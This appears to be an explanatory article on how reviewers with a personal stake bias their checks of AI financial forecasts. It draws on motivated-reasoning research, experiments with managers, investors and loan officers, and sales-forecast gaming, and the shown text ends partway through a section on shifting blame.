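# Human review of AI financial forecasts when the reviewer has a stake in the outcome

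## What is reviewed, and what a stake can do to the review

An *AI financial forecast* is a machine-learning or language model's prediction of a financial quantity, such as a company's revenue next quarter, its cash balance in June, the price of copper, or the losses a bank will take on its loans. Companies and banks use these forecasts to set budgets, plan borrowing and put money aside. They often have a person, the *reviewer*, check a forecast before they rely on it. The reviewer may accept, question or change it.

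Many reviewers have a *stake* in the forecast, meaning they gain or lose something depending on its value. This could be pay, a budget, blame, reputation, or a relationship with a client or boss. A stake can bias a review even when the reviewer is honest and every correction she makes is right.

### From the data to the decision

The process starts with data such as past sales, open orders and payment records. A model turns them into a forecast. The reviewer compares that number with whatever else she knows and then leaves it alone or changes it. Her change is an *override*, and the number that leaves the review is the *reviewed forecast*. Somebody then acts on it, often somebody who never saw the model's original figure. In symbols, with M for the model's forecast, O for the override and R for the reviewed forecast:

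R = M + O

When the reviewer changes nothing, O is zero. That is still a result of the review, and it matters below.

Banks also apply overrides to whole portfolios. For example, managers may add a sum, called an *overlay*, to a model's estimate of the losses on all of a bank's mortgages because they think the model does not account for a coming rise in unemployment. Banks use overlays mainly in provisions, the money they set aside for loans they do not expect to recover in full.

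AI is now common in finance departments, at least in large companies. KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) is based on a March 2026 survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders in 20 countries. Of their organisations, 75% were actively using AI in the finance function, compared with 30% in 2024, though the two surveys asked somewhat different questions. In financial planning, the share was 76%. Some 64% reported a moderate or significant improvement in forecast accuracy over the past year, and 33% were increasing human involvement in AI workflows ("human-in-the-loop" oversight) because of concerns about AI.

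These numbers need some discounting. Technology and financial services companies made up 58% of the sample, according to the press release from KPMG (2026). The accuracy gains are the leaders' own impressions, and KPMG sells assurance services for AI. None of the figures gives the share of AI forecasts that a person reviews, or the share where the reviewer has a stake. In the report, KPMG counts "the manual judgment built into the numbers" among the old weaknesses of planning and forecasting. A model can remove some of that judgement, but the people who used to supply it may put it back when they review the forecast.

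### A forecast of $100m and a threshold of $104m

The head of a division might review an AI model's forecast of her own division's revenue for next quarter. If the reviewed forecast is below $104m, head office will cut her hiring budget. A model forecast of $100m would be *unwelcome*, meaning that it hurts her stake, and a forecast of $106m would be *welcome*, meaning that it serves her stake.

The most obvious way for the reviewer to bias the result is to raise a low forecast. If the model forecasts revenue of $100m, she can add $4m for "momentum in the pipeline" and keep her budget. If revenue then comes in at $100m, her change has made an accurate forecast $4m too high.

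The division head can also bias the result by doing nothing. Suppose the model forecasts $100m in spring because nobody has entered a $4m contract in the data, and $106m in summer because the data contain a $4m order twice. She goes through the spring forecast line by line, finds the missing contract and adds it. In summer she finds $106m plausible and signs.

| $m | Model forecast | Override | Reviewed forecast | Actual revenue | Signed error before review | Signed error after review |
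|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 100 | +4 | 104 | 104 | −4 | 0 |
| Summer | 106 | 0 | 106 | 102 | +4 | +4 |
| Average | 103 | +2 | 105 | 103 | 0 | +2 |

*Signed error* is the forecast minus the actual result, so a positive value means that the forecast was too high. *Forecast value added* (FVA) ignores the sign. It is the reduction in average absolute error that the review achieves over the untouched model forecast. With A for the actual result:

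FVA = average of |M − A| − average of |R − A|

Here the review cut the average absolute error from $4m to $2m, so forecast value added is $2m. Her only override was exactly right. But the model's errors cancelled out over the two quarters, while the reviewed forecasts were $2m too high on average. The review has a *directional bias*, a tendency to move errors towards the side that serves the reviewer's stake. Someone with no stake who gave both quarters the same scrutiny would have caught both mistakes, and forecast value added would have been the full $4m.

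The fault was the missing correction in summer. The spring correction was fine, but the whole $2m shift appears to come from it because R − A = (M − A) + O, so review can change the average signed error only by the average override. An auditor who examined only the changes the reviewer made would find nothing to object to.

### Why a fair-minded reviewer may do this

The division head may not realize that she is treating the two quarters differently. People engage in *motivated reasoning* when they weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion they want, usually while believing they are being fair. The evidence for it in this section comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI or financial forecasts.

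The standard account of motivated reasoning is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer and tends to use the reasoning methods she considers most appropriate. With a directional goal, she wants a particular answer and tends to use the methods most likely to produce it. In both cases she reasons in the ordinary way, searching her memory for rules and facts that seem relevant and building a case from them. But a directional goal makes the search lopsided, so someone who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures.

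Kunda argues, however, that people do not believe whatever they like. They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. This leaves them with an "illusion of objectivity": the justification is real, but they do not notice that they could have used other things they know to justify the opposite conclusion. In the revenue example, the division head probably could not talk herself into $150m, but she may well be able to talk herself into $104m, since any sales pipeline contains a few deals that might close early. Forecasts leave a good deal of room for such judgments, and the threshold that matters to her is only 4% away.

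In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this asymmetry as a difference in the questions people ask. When people want a claim to be true, they in effect ask "Can I believe this?", and they can nearly always find some supporting evidence. If they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?", and they can answer no because nearly all evidence has some flaw.

Decision Science News, a website on decision research, describes two experiments from Peter Ditto and David Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). In one, participants judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept turning, looking for a reason to say something nice. In the other, participants tested themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency by putting saliva on a paper strip and waiting for it to change colour. The strip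 was ordinary paper and never changed. People who hoped for a change waited longer before accepting the result than people who hoped for none. Participants' stake in the result affected when they stopped checking, and something similar may explain the difference between a line-by-line review in spring and a quick signature in summer.

Extra checking of this kind can be sound. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, used a logic puzzle that only about one person in five usually solves. A questionnaire classed 44 Cornell students as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. Each student then tested a rule about a group of monks and rabbis, for example that everyone low in lability had died early. Four cards showed "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", each with the other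 half of that person's record on the back. The student could turn over two. For that rule, the correct choice is "low" and "late death", since only someone low in lability who died late can break it. Most people leave out "late death" because they look for cases that fit the rule.

Students were randomly assigned a rule that predicted early death for either their own type or the other type. Only 10% chose correctly when the rule was about the other type, compared with 46% when it was about their own. Wanting the rule to be false led students to look for the one case that could disprove it. Dawson and colleagues note that in earlier research, offering money for a correct answer had mostly made participants try harder but still fail.

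A stake may make a reviewer unusually sharp about an unwelcome forecast, rather than simply careless. Head office would lose useful scrutiny if it told her to examine a forecast of $100m less closely. The problem is her failure to examine a forecast of $106m with the same care.

Some psychologists question how much of this is due to motivation. As Kunda recounts, critics in the 1970s pointed out that people might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Hahn and Harris (2014) compared the evidence for motivated reasoning with normative models of how people should revise beliefs. The objection is reasonable in a finance department. A division head who has spent the month with her customers and expects $106m has good reason to double-check a forecast of $100m, even if her budget is safe. Random assignment, as in the card experiment,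 helps to separate wishes from prior knowledge, but that experiment had only 44 students, and nobody assigns division heads to budgets at random. Experiments with unwelcome AI output are closer to this situation, and the next section covers them.

Asking reviewers to be accurate may not be enough to offset the effect of a stake. In several of the experiments that Kunda reviews, people reasoned more carefully if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgement to others. Learning this afterwards made no difference. But the participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so the results leave open whether the same would hold for a reviewer whose hiring budget depends on the forecast.

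### Four things that resemble directional bias

A review can contain errors unrelated to the reviewer's stake, and a sound review can still favour the reviewer's interests. The same two quarters illustrate the differences.

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output with too little checking, whatever the output is. A division head with this bias approves a $100m forecast in spring as readily as a $106m forecast in summer, and she loses her hiring budget over a mistake she could have caught. Her signed errors are −$4m and +$4m, so they average zero. Forecast value added is also zero, because she changed neither forecast.

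*Algorithm aversion* means discounting a machine's output because a machine produced it, whatever the output is. Suppose the reviewer rejects both forecasts and submits her own rough estimates, $98m for spring and $108m for summer. The signed errors are −$6m and +$6m. The review has made the forecasts less accurate, with forecast value added at −$2m, but it has not tilted them, and she loses the budget because of the $98m estimate.

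In *knowing manipulation*, the reviewer believes $100m is right but enters $104m with an invented reason. A sincere reviewer may reach the same number by motivated reasoning, but the remedies probably differ. A threat of punishment may deter a reviewer who knows she is lying, while one who believes her own reasons will assume the threat is meant for somebody else.

Bias is hardest to distinguish from the honest use of *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer knows but the model's data don't include. Suppose a customer signed a $4m contract on Friday, after the data closed. Raising the forecast to $104m is then what the review is for, even though it also saves the reviewer's budget. A single override that serves her stake is therefore weak evidence of bias. Much depends on whether she would have reported a cancellation as quickly, so tests for bias use a long record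 of overrides.

### Fitting intentions

The division head has plenty of knowledge and authority, but Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a reviewer needs more than these. They hold that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions, which Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. She needs the means to intervene (causal power), enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risks (epistemic access), command of her own actions (self-control), which she may lack if she is exhausted or drunk, and the motivation to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The original paper defines fitting intentions as intentions "fitting for their role". An overseer who will not make the necessary effort is ineffective even if she meets the other three conditions.

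The division head is an awkward case for this condition. She put in a great deal of effort in spring, and she would say, probably sincerely, that she wants an accurate forecast. But how willing she is to work depends on which number she is looking at. If the condition of fitting intentions is to exclude her, it has to cover how evenly she applies her effort as well as what she sincerely means to do, and an interview can't establish how evenly she applies it.

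Reviewers cannot check everything, so some unevenness is inevitable. Faas and colleagues gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on certain kinds of answer, such as borderline cases or those where they expected the system to award points wrongly. None of them stood to gain from a particular mark. A reviewer with a stake in the outcome must also choose what to check, and the forecasts that already suit her are the easiest to skip.

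The other conditions do not make up for a failure of this one, and may make it worse. More authority lets the division head move the number further. More knowledge helps her justify the change convincingly, and on Kunda's account motivated reasoning is limited by the justifications a person can find. Head office cannot simply replace her with someone who knows less, because she is the person most likely to have heard about Friday's contract.

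In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide an AI application into a task layer, where people and a system do the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. The division head sits in both, since she runs the business whose revenue the model forecasts and also judges the forecast. They warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases, and they distinguish correcting single outputs in real time from examining results in aggregate. The $2m lean in the example is visible only in aggregate. The spring override was correct and the summer miss was an ordinary forecasting error, so neither would have given head office much reason to suspect the review.

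## Evidence that reviewers test unwelcome forecasts harder

A direct test of the division head's problem would randomly assign reviewers to gain from either a high or a low number, then let them change an AI financial forecast. None of the experiments below does all of that. Only one combines an algorithm with randomly assigned stakes, and it does not let participants change the forecast. Of the rest, one lacks the random stakes and the others lack the algorithm. The case that reviewers test unwelcome AI forecasts harder therefore rests on combining their results.

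### Managers who leave a low rating unused

Managers have to keep working with the staff they rate, which gives them a stake in a good rating. *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell* (2026), by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys in The Accounting Review, used an experiment with 242 experienced managers to examine how this stake affects the use of an algorithm. UNSW BusinessThink, from the business school where Cheng and Humphreys work, reports the main results in *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*

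Each manager evaluated a hypothetical employee and could use an algorithm's customer relationship score. The researchers randomly assigned managers to see either a high or a low recommended rating. About 60% of those shown the high rating used it, compared with about 42% of those shown the low one. In a supplementary analysis, reluctance to use the low rating was associated with concern about damaging the relationship rather than with a considered view that the algorithm was technically flawed.

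About 40% of managers did not use the rating even when it was high. This looks more like ordinary algorithm aversion than dislike of the result, so their stake in the outcome would explain at most the additional 18 percentage points.

The task differs considerably from reviewing a revenue forecast. A performance rating has no later result to show whether the manager or the algorithm was right. These managers also chose between using the algorithm and relying on their own judgement, whereas a forecast reviewer usually starts from the model's number and adjusts it. The employee was imaginary, so no manager faced an awkward conversation afterwards. The gap might well be larger if the manager had a real relationship with the employee.

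The researchers also varied how much control managers had. Some could adjust nothing, some could adjust the final score, and some could change the weights that the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback. Managers who could adjust the final score were no more likely to use a low rating than those who could adjust nothing. Letting managers change the weights raised use of a low rating to 63%, about the same as for a high rating. When the rating was high, the type of control made no difference.

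Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to perceived understanding. Managers who could change the weights felt they knew how the algorithm worked, and this feeling predicted use, while time spent experimenting and a general sense of autonomy did not. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, an earlier conference abstract of the experiment, gives the same two explanations: managers avoided low ratings to keep a good relationship, and were more willing to use them when they felt they understood the algorithm.

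If the 242 managers were spread evenly over the six combinations of rating and control, each group had about 40 people, so the 63% represents roughly 25 managers, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The increase may also have occurred because managers could change the weights to raise a low rating before accepting it. Similarly, if the division head could decide how heavily the revenue model counts deals still under negotiation, she might accept its forecasts more often, but those forecasts would partly reflect her own judgment.

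The failure of score adjustment may not apply to finance either. UNSW BusinessThink notes that earlier research in other settings, including sales forecasting, suggested people are more willing to use an algorithm's output if they can adjust it. The results may differ because a sales forecaster doesn't have to explain the number to the person it describes.

### Investors with a randomly assigned stake

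Lin and colleagues' experiment assigned the rating at random, but every manager had the same reason to prefer a high one. Experiments on investors instead assign the stake at random. They involve earnings forecasts, which are much closer to the division head's work, but the information comes from analysts, news reports or company managers rather than an AI model.

The researchers give each participant either a *long* position in a company, which earns more if the company does well, or a *short* position, which earns more if it does badly. Good news is therefore welcome to participants with long positions and unwelcome to those with short positions.

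Hales (2007), in *Directional Preferences, Information Processing, and Investors' Forecasts of Earnings*, found that investors tended to "agree unthinkingly" with information suggesting they would make money and to dispute information suggesting they would lose it. Han and Tan (2009) describe the design in *Investors' Reactions to Management Earnings Guidance*. Participants gained if earnings per share were on their side of an arbitrary benchmark, and they read 14 analysts' forecasts at varying distances from it. Long investors were more optimistic than short investors, and the difference was clearer when the analysts' consensus was unwelcome.

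In *Who Believes the Hype?*, Hales, Kuang and Venkataraman (2011) looked for signs of how closely people read. They randomly gave 72 MBA students a long or short position in a real company, identified by a false name. All the students saw the same eight quarters of accounts and the same eight analysts' forecasts of earnings growth, which averaged 3.93%. They also read five items of good news, written in vivid language for half the students (sales "jumped") and in plain language for the other half (sales "increased"). Each student then forecast earnings growth.

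Overall, long investors forecast growth of 6.48% and short investors 4.67%. Based on the published standard deviations, this gap is about 1.8 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The effect of the wording is more revealing, because long investors gave nearly the same forecast whichever version they read, while short investors forecast 3.05% after the plain version and 6.29% after the vivid one. Hales and colleagues infer that people who welcomed the news took it at face value, while those who did not welcome it read closely enough for the wording to affect their forecasts.

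Hales and colleagues ran a second experiment, with bad news, to test whether short positions make people more careful whatever the news. This time the wording affected long investors but not short investors, the reverse of the first result. So the closer reading depended on whether the news was unwelcome, not on the type of position.

Closer reading did not necessarily improve judgement. "Jumped" and "increased" described the same event, but the choice of word moved short investors' average forecast by more than three percentage points. In the card puzzle that Dawson and colleagues used, wanting to disprove the rule helped people find the right answer. The short investors had no error to find, and their extra attention made them more susceptible to tone.

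Han and Tan varied how much room a forecast left for interpretation. They gave 161 business and finance students in Hong Kong a disguised company's accounts and the analysts' consensus forecast of 10.5 cents per share for the coming quarter. Most students had a long or short position, and the rest had none. The students then read a forecast from the company's management that was either good or bad news compared with the consensus. Management gave either a single figure or a range centred on that figure.

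| Experiment | News | Average forecast, long investors | Average forecast, short investors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hales and colleagues (earnings growth, %) | Good, plain wording | 6.42 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| | Good, vivid wording | 6.53 | 6.29 | 0.24 |
| Han and Tan (cents per share) | Good, range of 8.5 to 14.5 | 13.96 | 10.06 | 3.90 |
| | Good, single figure of 11.5 | 11.22 | 11.08 | 0.14 |
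| | Bad, range of 6.5 to 12.5 | 9.21 | 9.20 | 0.01 |

Long and short investors nearly agreed when management gave a single figure. When it gave a range with the same midpoint, long investors settled near the top and short investors below the middle. This fits Kunda's argument that people need a justification for the conclusion they want, since a range contains many defensible numbers. If the finding carries over to AI forecasts, a reviewer with a stake in the outcome has more room to favor a convenient number when the model reports a range than when it reports a single figure. Hiding the uncertainty would be a poor remedy, though, because the reviewer needs to know how reliable the forecast is.

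The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that people resist unwelcome forecasts. Long investors had just read that earnings would probably disappoint, roughly the division head's position in spring. Their range went up to 12.5 cents, so they could have argued for 11 or 12. Instead, their estimates averaged 9.21 cents, almost exactly the same as short investors' and close to the 9.13 cents of students with no position.

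Han and Tan had predicted this. Managers like to announce good news, so when they announce bad news, people tend to believe them and have less room to dispute it. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Participants did not rate the bad news as less ambiguous than the good news, although those who thought the market would see the guidance more positively did rate it as more ambiguous. The statistical test that combined position, type of news and form of guidance was also only marginally significant (p = 0.10). So it's unclear whether people would accept an unwelcome forecast from a model as readily. A revenue model has no incentive to make the company look good, but managers have other reasons to distrust algorithms.

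The table does not show whether a gap between long and short investors arose because the long investors' estimates were too high, the short investors' were too low, or both. Han and Tan included students without a position, who could serve as a comparison, only for the bad news. This matters to a company because a review is biased only by the difference between an interested reviewer's number and the number she would have given with nothing at stake.

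### Choosing not to see an explanation

The division head's mistake in the summer was not looking. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) comes closest to testing this with a real AI prediction of a financial outcome and a randomly assigned stake, although people avoided a special kind of information.

*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private US lender. Participants reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. In each pair, an AI system gave one borrower less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation to fund only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both loans. The loans were real, and a randomly selected response could decide who received one.

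Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others earned $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. Some versions of the explanation used SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs and so can show whether a borrower's race or gender raised the risk score.

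In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was about 10 points in one version that drew attention to a fairness audit.

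Participants were avoiding information about discrimination. When an explanation showed them that race and gender had raised the risk score, they became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which meant giving up the most profitable choice. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy did not explain this shift. The explanation seems to have made the prediction uncomfortable to act on without reducing their trust in it. Participants who didn't look could follow the recommendation, keep a good chance of the bonus and avoid knowing that they had profited from discrimination.

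Chan checked whether participants with a stake simply disliked extra information. In one version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even, and the difference between the two pay groups almost disappeared. The difference also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial.

This makes the experiment weaker evidence about revenue forecasts than it first appears. A bonus for repayment rewards an accurate prediction of who will repay, whereas the division head gains from a high forecast even if it is wrong. The explanation she skips in summer contained ordinary financial information, and would have shown her that an order appeared twice in the data. But that explanation would have threatened her hiring budget, and a financial explanation posed no such threat to Chan's participants. The experiment shows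 that people with a stake will skip information that makes a profitable choice uncomfortable. It did not test whether they also skip information that would show a welcome forecast to be wrong.

The avoidance result is fairly solid. In *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan (2025) registered a plan before collecting the data, with a target of 2,500 participants. The two primary outcomes were the choice to see the explanation and the choice to see the prediction, and the loan decision was a secondary outcome. However, the experiment had many versions, so the overall direction of the effect deserves more weight than its exact size in any one version.

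### Optimism, private information and knowing distortion

Motivated reasoning is not the only reason a reviewer may examine low forecasts more closely than high ones. She may honestly expect a high number, have information the model lacks, or be distorting the forecast on purpose.

Honest optimism can look just like bias. Suppose that before the division head sees the model's forecast M, she expects revenue of E. A sensible reviewer averages the two, giving her own expectation some weight w between 0 and 1:

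R = wE + (1 − w)M

The override is then:

O = w(E − M)

If her errors and the model's are unrelated and neither source is biased, the most accurate w is the variance of the model's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. When both sources are equally reliable, w is one half.

If she expects $106m, she adds $3m to a model forecast of $100m and leaves a forecast of $106m unchanged. This is the same pattern as in the spring and summer reviews, but it involves no motivated reasoning.

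A forecast of $112m would help to distinguish honest optimism from the influence of the reviewer's stake. It is as far above her expectation as $100m is below it, so an honest optimist should find it just as suspicious and cut it by $3m. A reviewer who reasons from her stake would probably let it through. Scrutiny should grow with the forecast's distance from her expectation in either direction if she is only optimistic, but depend on which side of the $104m threshold the forecast falls if she is reasoning from her stake.

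This test has a weakness, because the stake may have caused the optimism. A division head whose hiring depends on $104m may have talked herself into expecting $106m weeks before the model ran, and she would then apply the formula correctly to a biased expectation. Assigning stakes at random solves this problem because both groups then start with the same expectations on average. Any later difference between them, including a difference in what they expect, comes from the stake.

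The experiment by Lin and colleagues can't rule out honest optimism in this way. UNSW BusinessThink cites studies in which 60% to 70% of employees received one of the top two ratings, regardless of how performance was distributed. A manager used to such ratings may find a low one implausible even if they aren't concerned about their relationship with the employee. The link with relationship concerns counts against this explanation, but it is a correlation among people who all had the same stake.

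Private information is easier to exclude in a laboratory than in a company. Hales and colleagues, like Han and Tan, gave every participant the same facts about a disguised firm. In field data, a reviewer's knowledge, optimism and incentives are hard to separate. Easterwood and Nutt (1999), for example, found that stock analysts underreact to bad earnings news and overreact to good news. An experimental paper co-written by Williams, an economist at Indiana University, points out that Easterwood and Nutt's data could not distinguish the effect of analysts' incentives from errors that any investor might make.

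Chan's second experiment suggests that even a reviewer with useful private information may use it badly. Participants judged a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They could pay for an explanation that would show whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent that time on a full-time professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was probably wrong if the gap had caused it. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the logic step by step.

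These participants were paid for accuracy and had no fairness dilemma. A division head who knows about Friday's contract may make the same mistake and add $4m without checking whether the model has already counted the deal. If it has, her forecast will be too high, and an observer could easily blame her stake when she had only failed to combine two pieces of information. But if that mistake is the only cause, she should be just as likely to count a cancellation twice.

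The investor experiments rule out the remaining explanation, that participants knowingly distorted their forecasts, because a participant's forecast had no effect on what her position paid. In the experiment by Hales and colleagues, participants gained or lost tickets for a chance to win $50 according to the company's actual earnings growth, which they could not influence, and they earned more tickets for an accurate forecast. A long investor who knowingly forecast too much growth would only have reduced her chance of winning. Han and Tan used a similar scheme with cash and a prize for the most accurate forecast. If anything, a cautious long investor in their experiment had a reason to forecast low, since the prize would then offset some of her loss if earnings disappointed, but the gap in forecasts went the other way.

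It is harder to rule out that the managers distorted their judgments knowingly. A manager who privately agrees with a low rating may still not use it because she wants to avoid a quarrel with the employee, and concern for the relationship is as consistent with that behaviour as with sincere doubt. The improvement from adjusting the calculation suggests that at least some of the doubt was sincere, because understanding an algorithm should not help a manager who already believes it. But understanding it might help her explain the rating to the employee, which would make a quarrel less likely.

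Chan's participants fall somewhere between sincerity and dishonesty, because they falsified nothing but declined an explanation they knew was available. Altiorem reports that when other participants could reduce the bonuses of lender-paid loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations, they imposed penalties equal to 13.3% of earnings, and that the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

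| Experiment | Source of the number | How participants got their stake | Explanations that the design excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Algorithm | All had the same one | Private information |
| Chan, loan decisions | AI model | Random assignment | Optimism, private information |
| Hales and colleagues | News reports and analysts | Random assignment | Optimism, private information, knowing distortion |
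| Han and Tan | Company management | Assigned by the researchers | Optimism, private information, knowing distortion |

The studies that rule out the most rival explanations did not involve AI, and the one that combined an AI prediction with a randomly assigned stake measured whether people looked at an explanation, not whether they corrected a number. A stake alone can probably bias how people interpret financial information, at least when the information is open to interpretation. It is reasonable to infer that the same happens when people review AI financial forecasts, but Han and Tan's result for bad news is a reason not to assume it in every case.

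An experiment could close much of this gap without new methods. Finance staff would review AI forecasts for disguised companies, and the researcher would randomly give them a stake in a high number, a stake in a low number or no stake. Some forecasts would contain planted errors of equal size, half too high and half too low. Honest optimists would catch the same errors whatever their stake, reviewers with automation bias would miss errors in both directions, and motivated reviewers would catch more of the errors that went against their interests. The researcher could also pay half the reviewers based on the company's actual result, which they cannot change, and the other half based on the number they submit. Any bias in the first group would have to be sincere, and the extra bias in the second group would give a rough upper limit on how much of the distortion is deliberate.

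## Working out who has a stake and in which direction

In the investor experiments, the researchers knew who wanted a high number because they had handed out the positions themselves. A company has to work this out. Asking people is a poor way to start, since a reviewer who reasons towards the number she wants usually believes she is being fair. Pay plans, budget rules and loan agreements are better evidence, and a company can go through them in three steps:

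1. List everyone who can change the forecast, the data behind it, or the way the company uses it.
2. For each person, write down what she gains or loses if the forecast rises by $1m, and if it falls by $1m, while actual revenue stays the same.
3. Mark any forecast at which the gain or loss jumps.

More than one person usually has a stake in a forecast. In the division head's case, sales staff enter the contracts, an analyst chooses the data and the model's settings, the division head reviews the result, and the finance director may quote it to investors. Protzner, in a dissertation on demand forecasting, notes that departments usually shape forecasts to suit their own goals and that it is often unclear who owns the forecast.

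Nearly everyone in a company gains when revenue is high, so the second step holds actual revenue fixed to isolate what a person gains from the forecast itself.

The third step shows where a stake is likely to matter. The division head gains nothing when the forecast rises from $97m to $98m, but a rise from $103m to $104m saves her hiring budget. Her stake is most likely to affect the review when the model's forecast is a few million dollars below the threshold, a gap small enough to close with a plausible argument.

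### A budget that rewards high forecasts and a bonus that rewards low ones

Suppose the division head would give up $30,000 in pay to keep the hiring budget. If the budget is her only stake, she wants a forecast of at least $104m.

Now suppose head office also makes the reviewed forecast her sales target, and pays her $10,000 for every $1m by which revenue beats it. With R for the reviewed forecast and A for the revenue she expects, both in $m, her gain in dollars is:

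Gain = 30,000 (only if R is at least 104) + 10,000 × (A − R) (only if A is above R)

The table assumes that she can defend any number within $4m of what she expects and that nobody penalises her for a poor forecast. The last column uses half the bonus rate.

| Revenue she expects | Forecast she submits | Value of hiring budget | Bonus | Total | Total with bonus of $5,000 per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
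| $100m | $96m | 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| | $100m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | $104m | $30,000 | 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| $106m | $102m | 0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| | $104m | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| | $106m | $30,000 | 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

If she expects $100m, she does best by submitting $96m with the larger bonus, which is worth more to her than the budget, and $104m with the smaller bonus, which is worth less. Her best choice changes at a bonus of $7,500 per $1m, where beating the target by $4m is worth as much as the budget. With either bonus, the honest forecast of $100m pays her the least of the three.

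If she expects $106m, her best choice under either bonus is to forecast $104m, because she keeps the budget and expects to beat the forecast by $2m. So with the smaller bonus, she would change forecasts of both $100m and $106m to $104m. If her expectations were right, her signed errors would be +$4m and −$2m, which average only +$1m even though she had distorted both forecasts. A cluster of reviewed forecasts at $104m would be more informative than the average error.

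Head office will rarely know that the budget is worth $30,000 to her. A rough guess is enough when her stake in one direction is clearly larger than her stake in the other. When the two are close, head office should record the direction as uncertain.

The incentive to forecast low is familiar from ordinary sales forecasting. *Paul Goodwin on misbehaving forecasting agents* (2016), a blog post from the software company SAS, points out that salespeople gain from a low forecast when their quota depends on it. It also describes a case from Goodwin's research in which a marketing department deliberately forecast low so that it could impress senior management by beating the forecast.

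### Seven games in sales forecasting

Most of the evidence on how departments distort forecasts concerns sales and demand, and most of it predates modern AI. Mello (2009), in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains*, describes "games" in which people deliberately manipulate a forecasting process for personal, group or corporate advantage. SAS's *Gaming the forecast* (2014) summarises his seven categories. The directions in the table follow from those descriptions.

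| Game | What the person does | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Keeps the forecast in line with a sales or financial goal she doesn't expect to reach | Up |
| Filtering | Sets the forecast to the amount of product available for sale | Down, when demand exceeds supply |
| Hedging | Overstates sales to secure extra product or production capacity | Up |
| Sandbagging | Understates sales to lower expectations | Down |
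| Second-guessing | Changes the forecast on instinct | Either |
| Spinning | Picks the number that will get the best reaction | Either, depending on the audience |
| Withholding | Keeps current sales information to herself | Up if she hides bad news, down if she hides good news |

The same salesperson may have reasons to push forecasts both up and down. SAS's tongue-in-cheek advice is to send high forecasts to supply planners, so that customers get their orders, and low ones to sales managers, so that quotas stay within reach. A company's list of stakes therefore needs a separate line for each use of a forecast. If one AI forecast serves both purposes, the salesperson has to choose between raising and lowering it, much like the division head with her budget and bonus.

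Stakes can also differ by product. The magazine Strategic Finance describes an agricultural chemicals manufacturer whose planners had to ration scarce ingredients among products. This gave sales managers a reason to forecast high, especially for products that shared those ingredients.

The division head can withhold information without overriding the forecast. If she hears of a cancellation and keeps quiet, the forecast is too high before she reviews it. Second-guessing doesn't fit the definition of a game well, because a person who follows her instinct may be entirely honest and gain nothing.

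In *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, Oliva and Watson (2009) studied a consumer electronics company and distinguished intentional bias, which comes from misaligned incentives and the distribution of power, from unintentional bias, which comes from blind spots in information and procedures. A list of stakes will not reveal those blind spots. Motivated reasoning does not fit obviously into either category, because it starts with an incentive but requires no intent.

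They also found that a new system for coordinating forecasts creates new biases even if it deals with the old ones. A company should therefore go through the list again when it changes its pay plan or starts using an existing forecast for something new.

### Somebody else to blame

A reviewer may care less about the forecast than about who has to answer for it. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with 143 managers from German-speaking countries. Each ran an imaginary business that made walking aids and received a sales forecast from an adviser described as either a human marketing expert or an AI. Everyone received the same forecast, which was deliberately poor because its method was unsuited to sales with a rising trend. The managers could adjust it, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

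A manager whose final forecast missed by more than 10% had to write a justification. But in half of the conditions, a manager who left the adviser's number unchanged was excused, so the adviser could take the blame.

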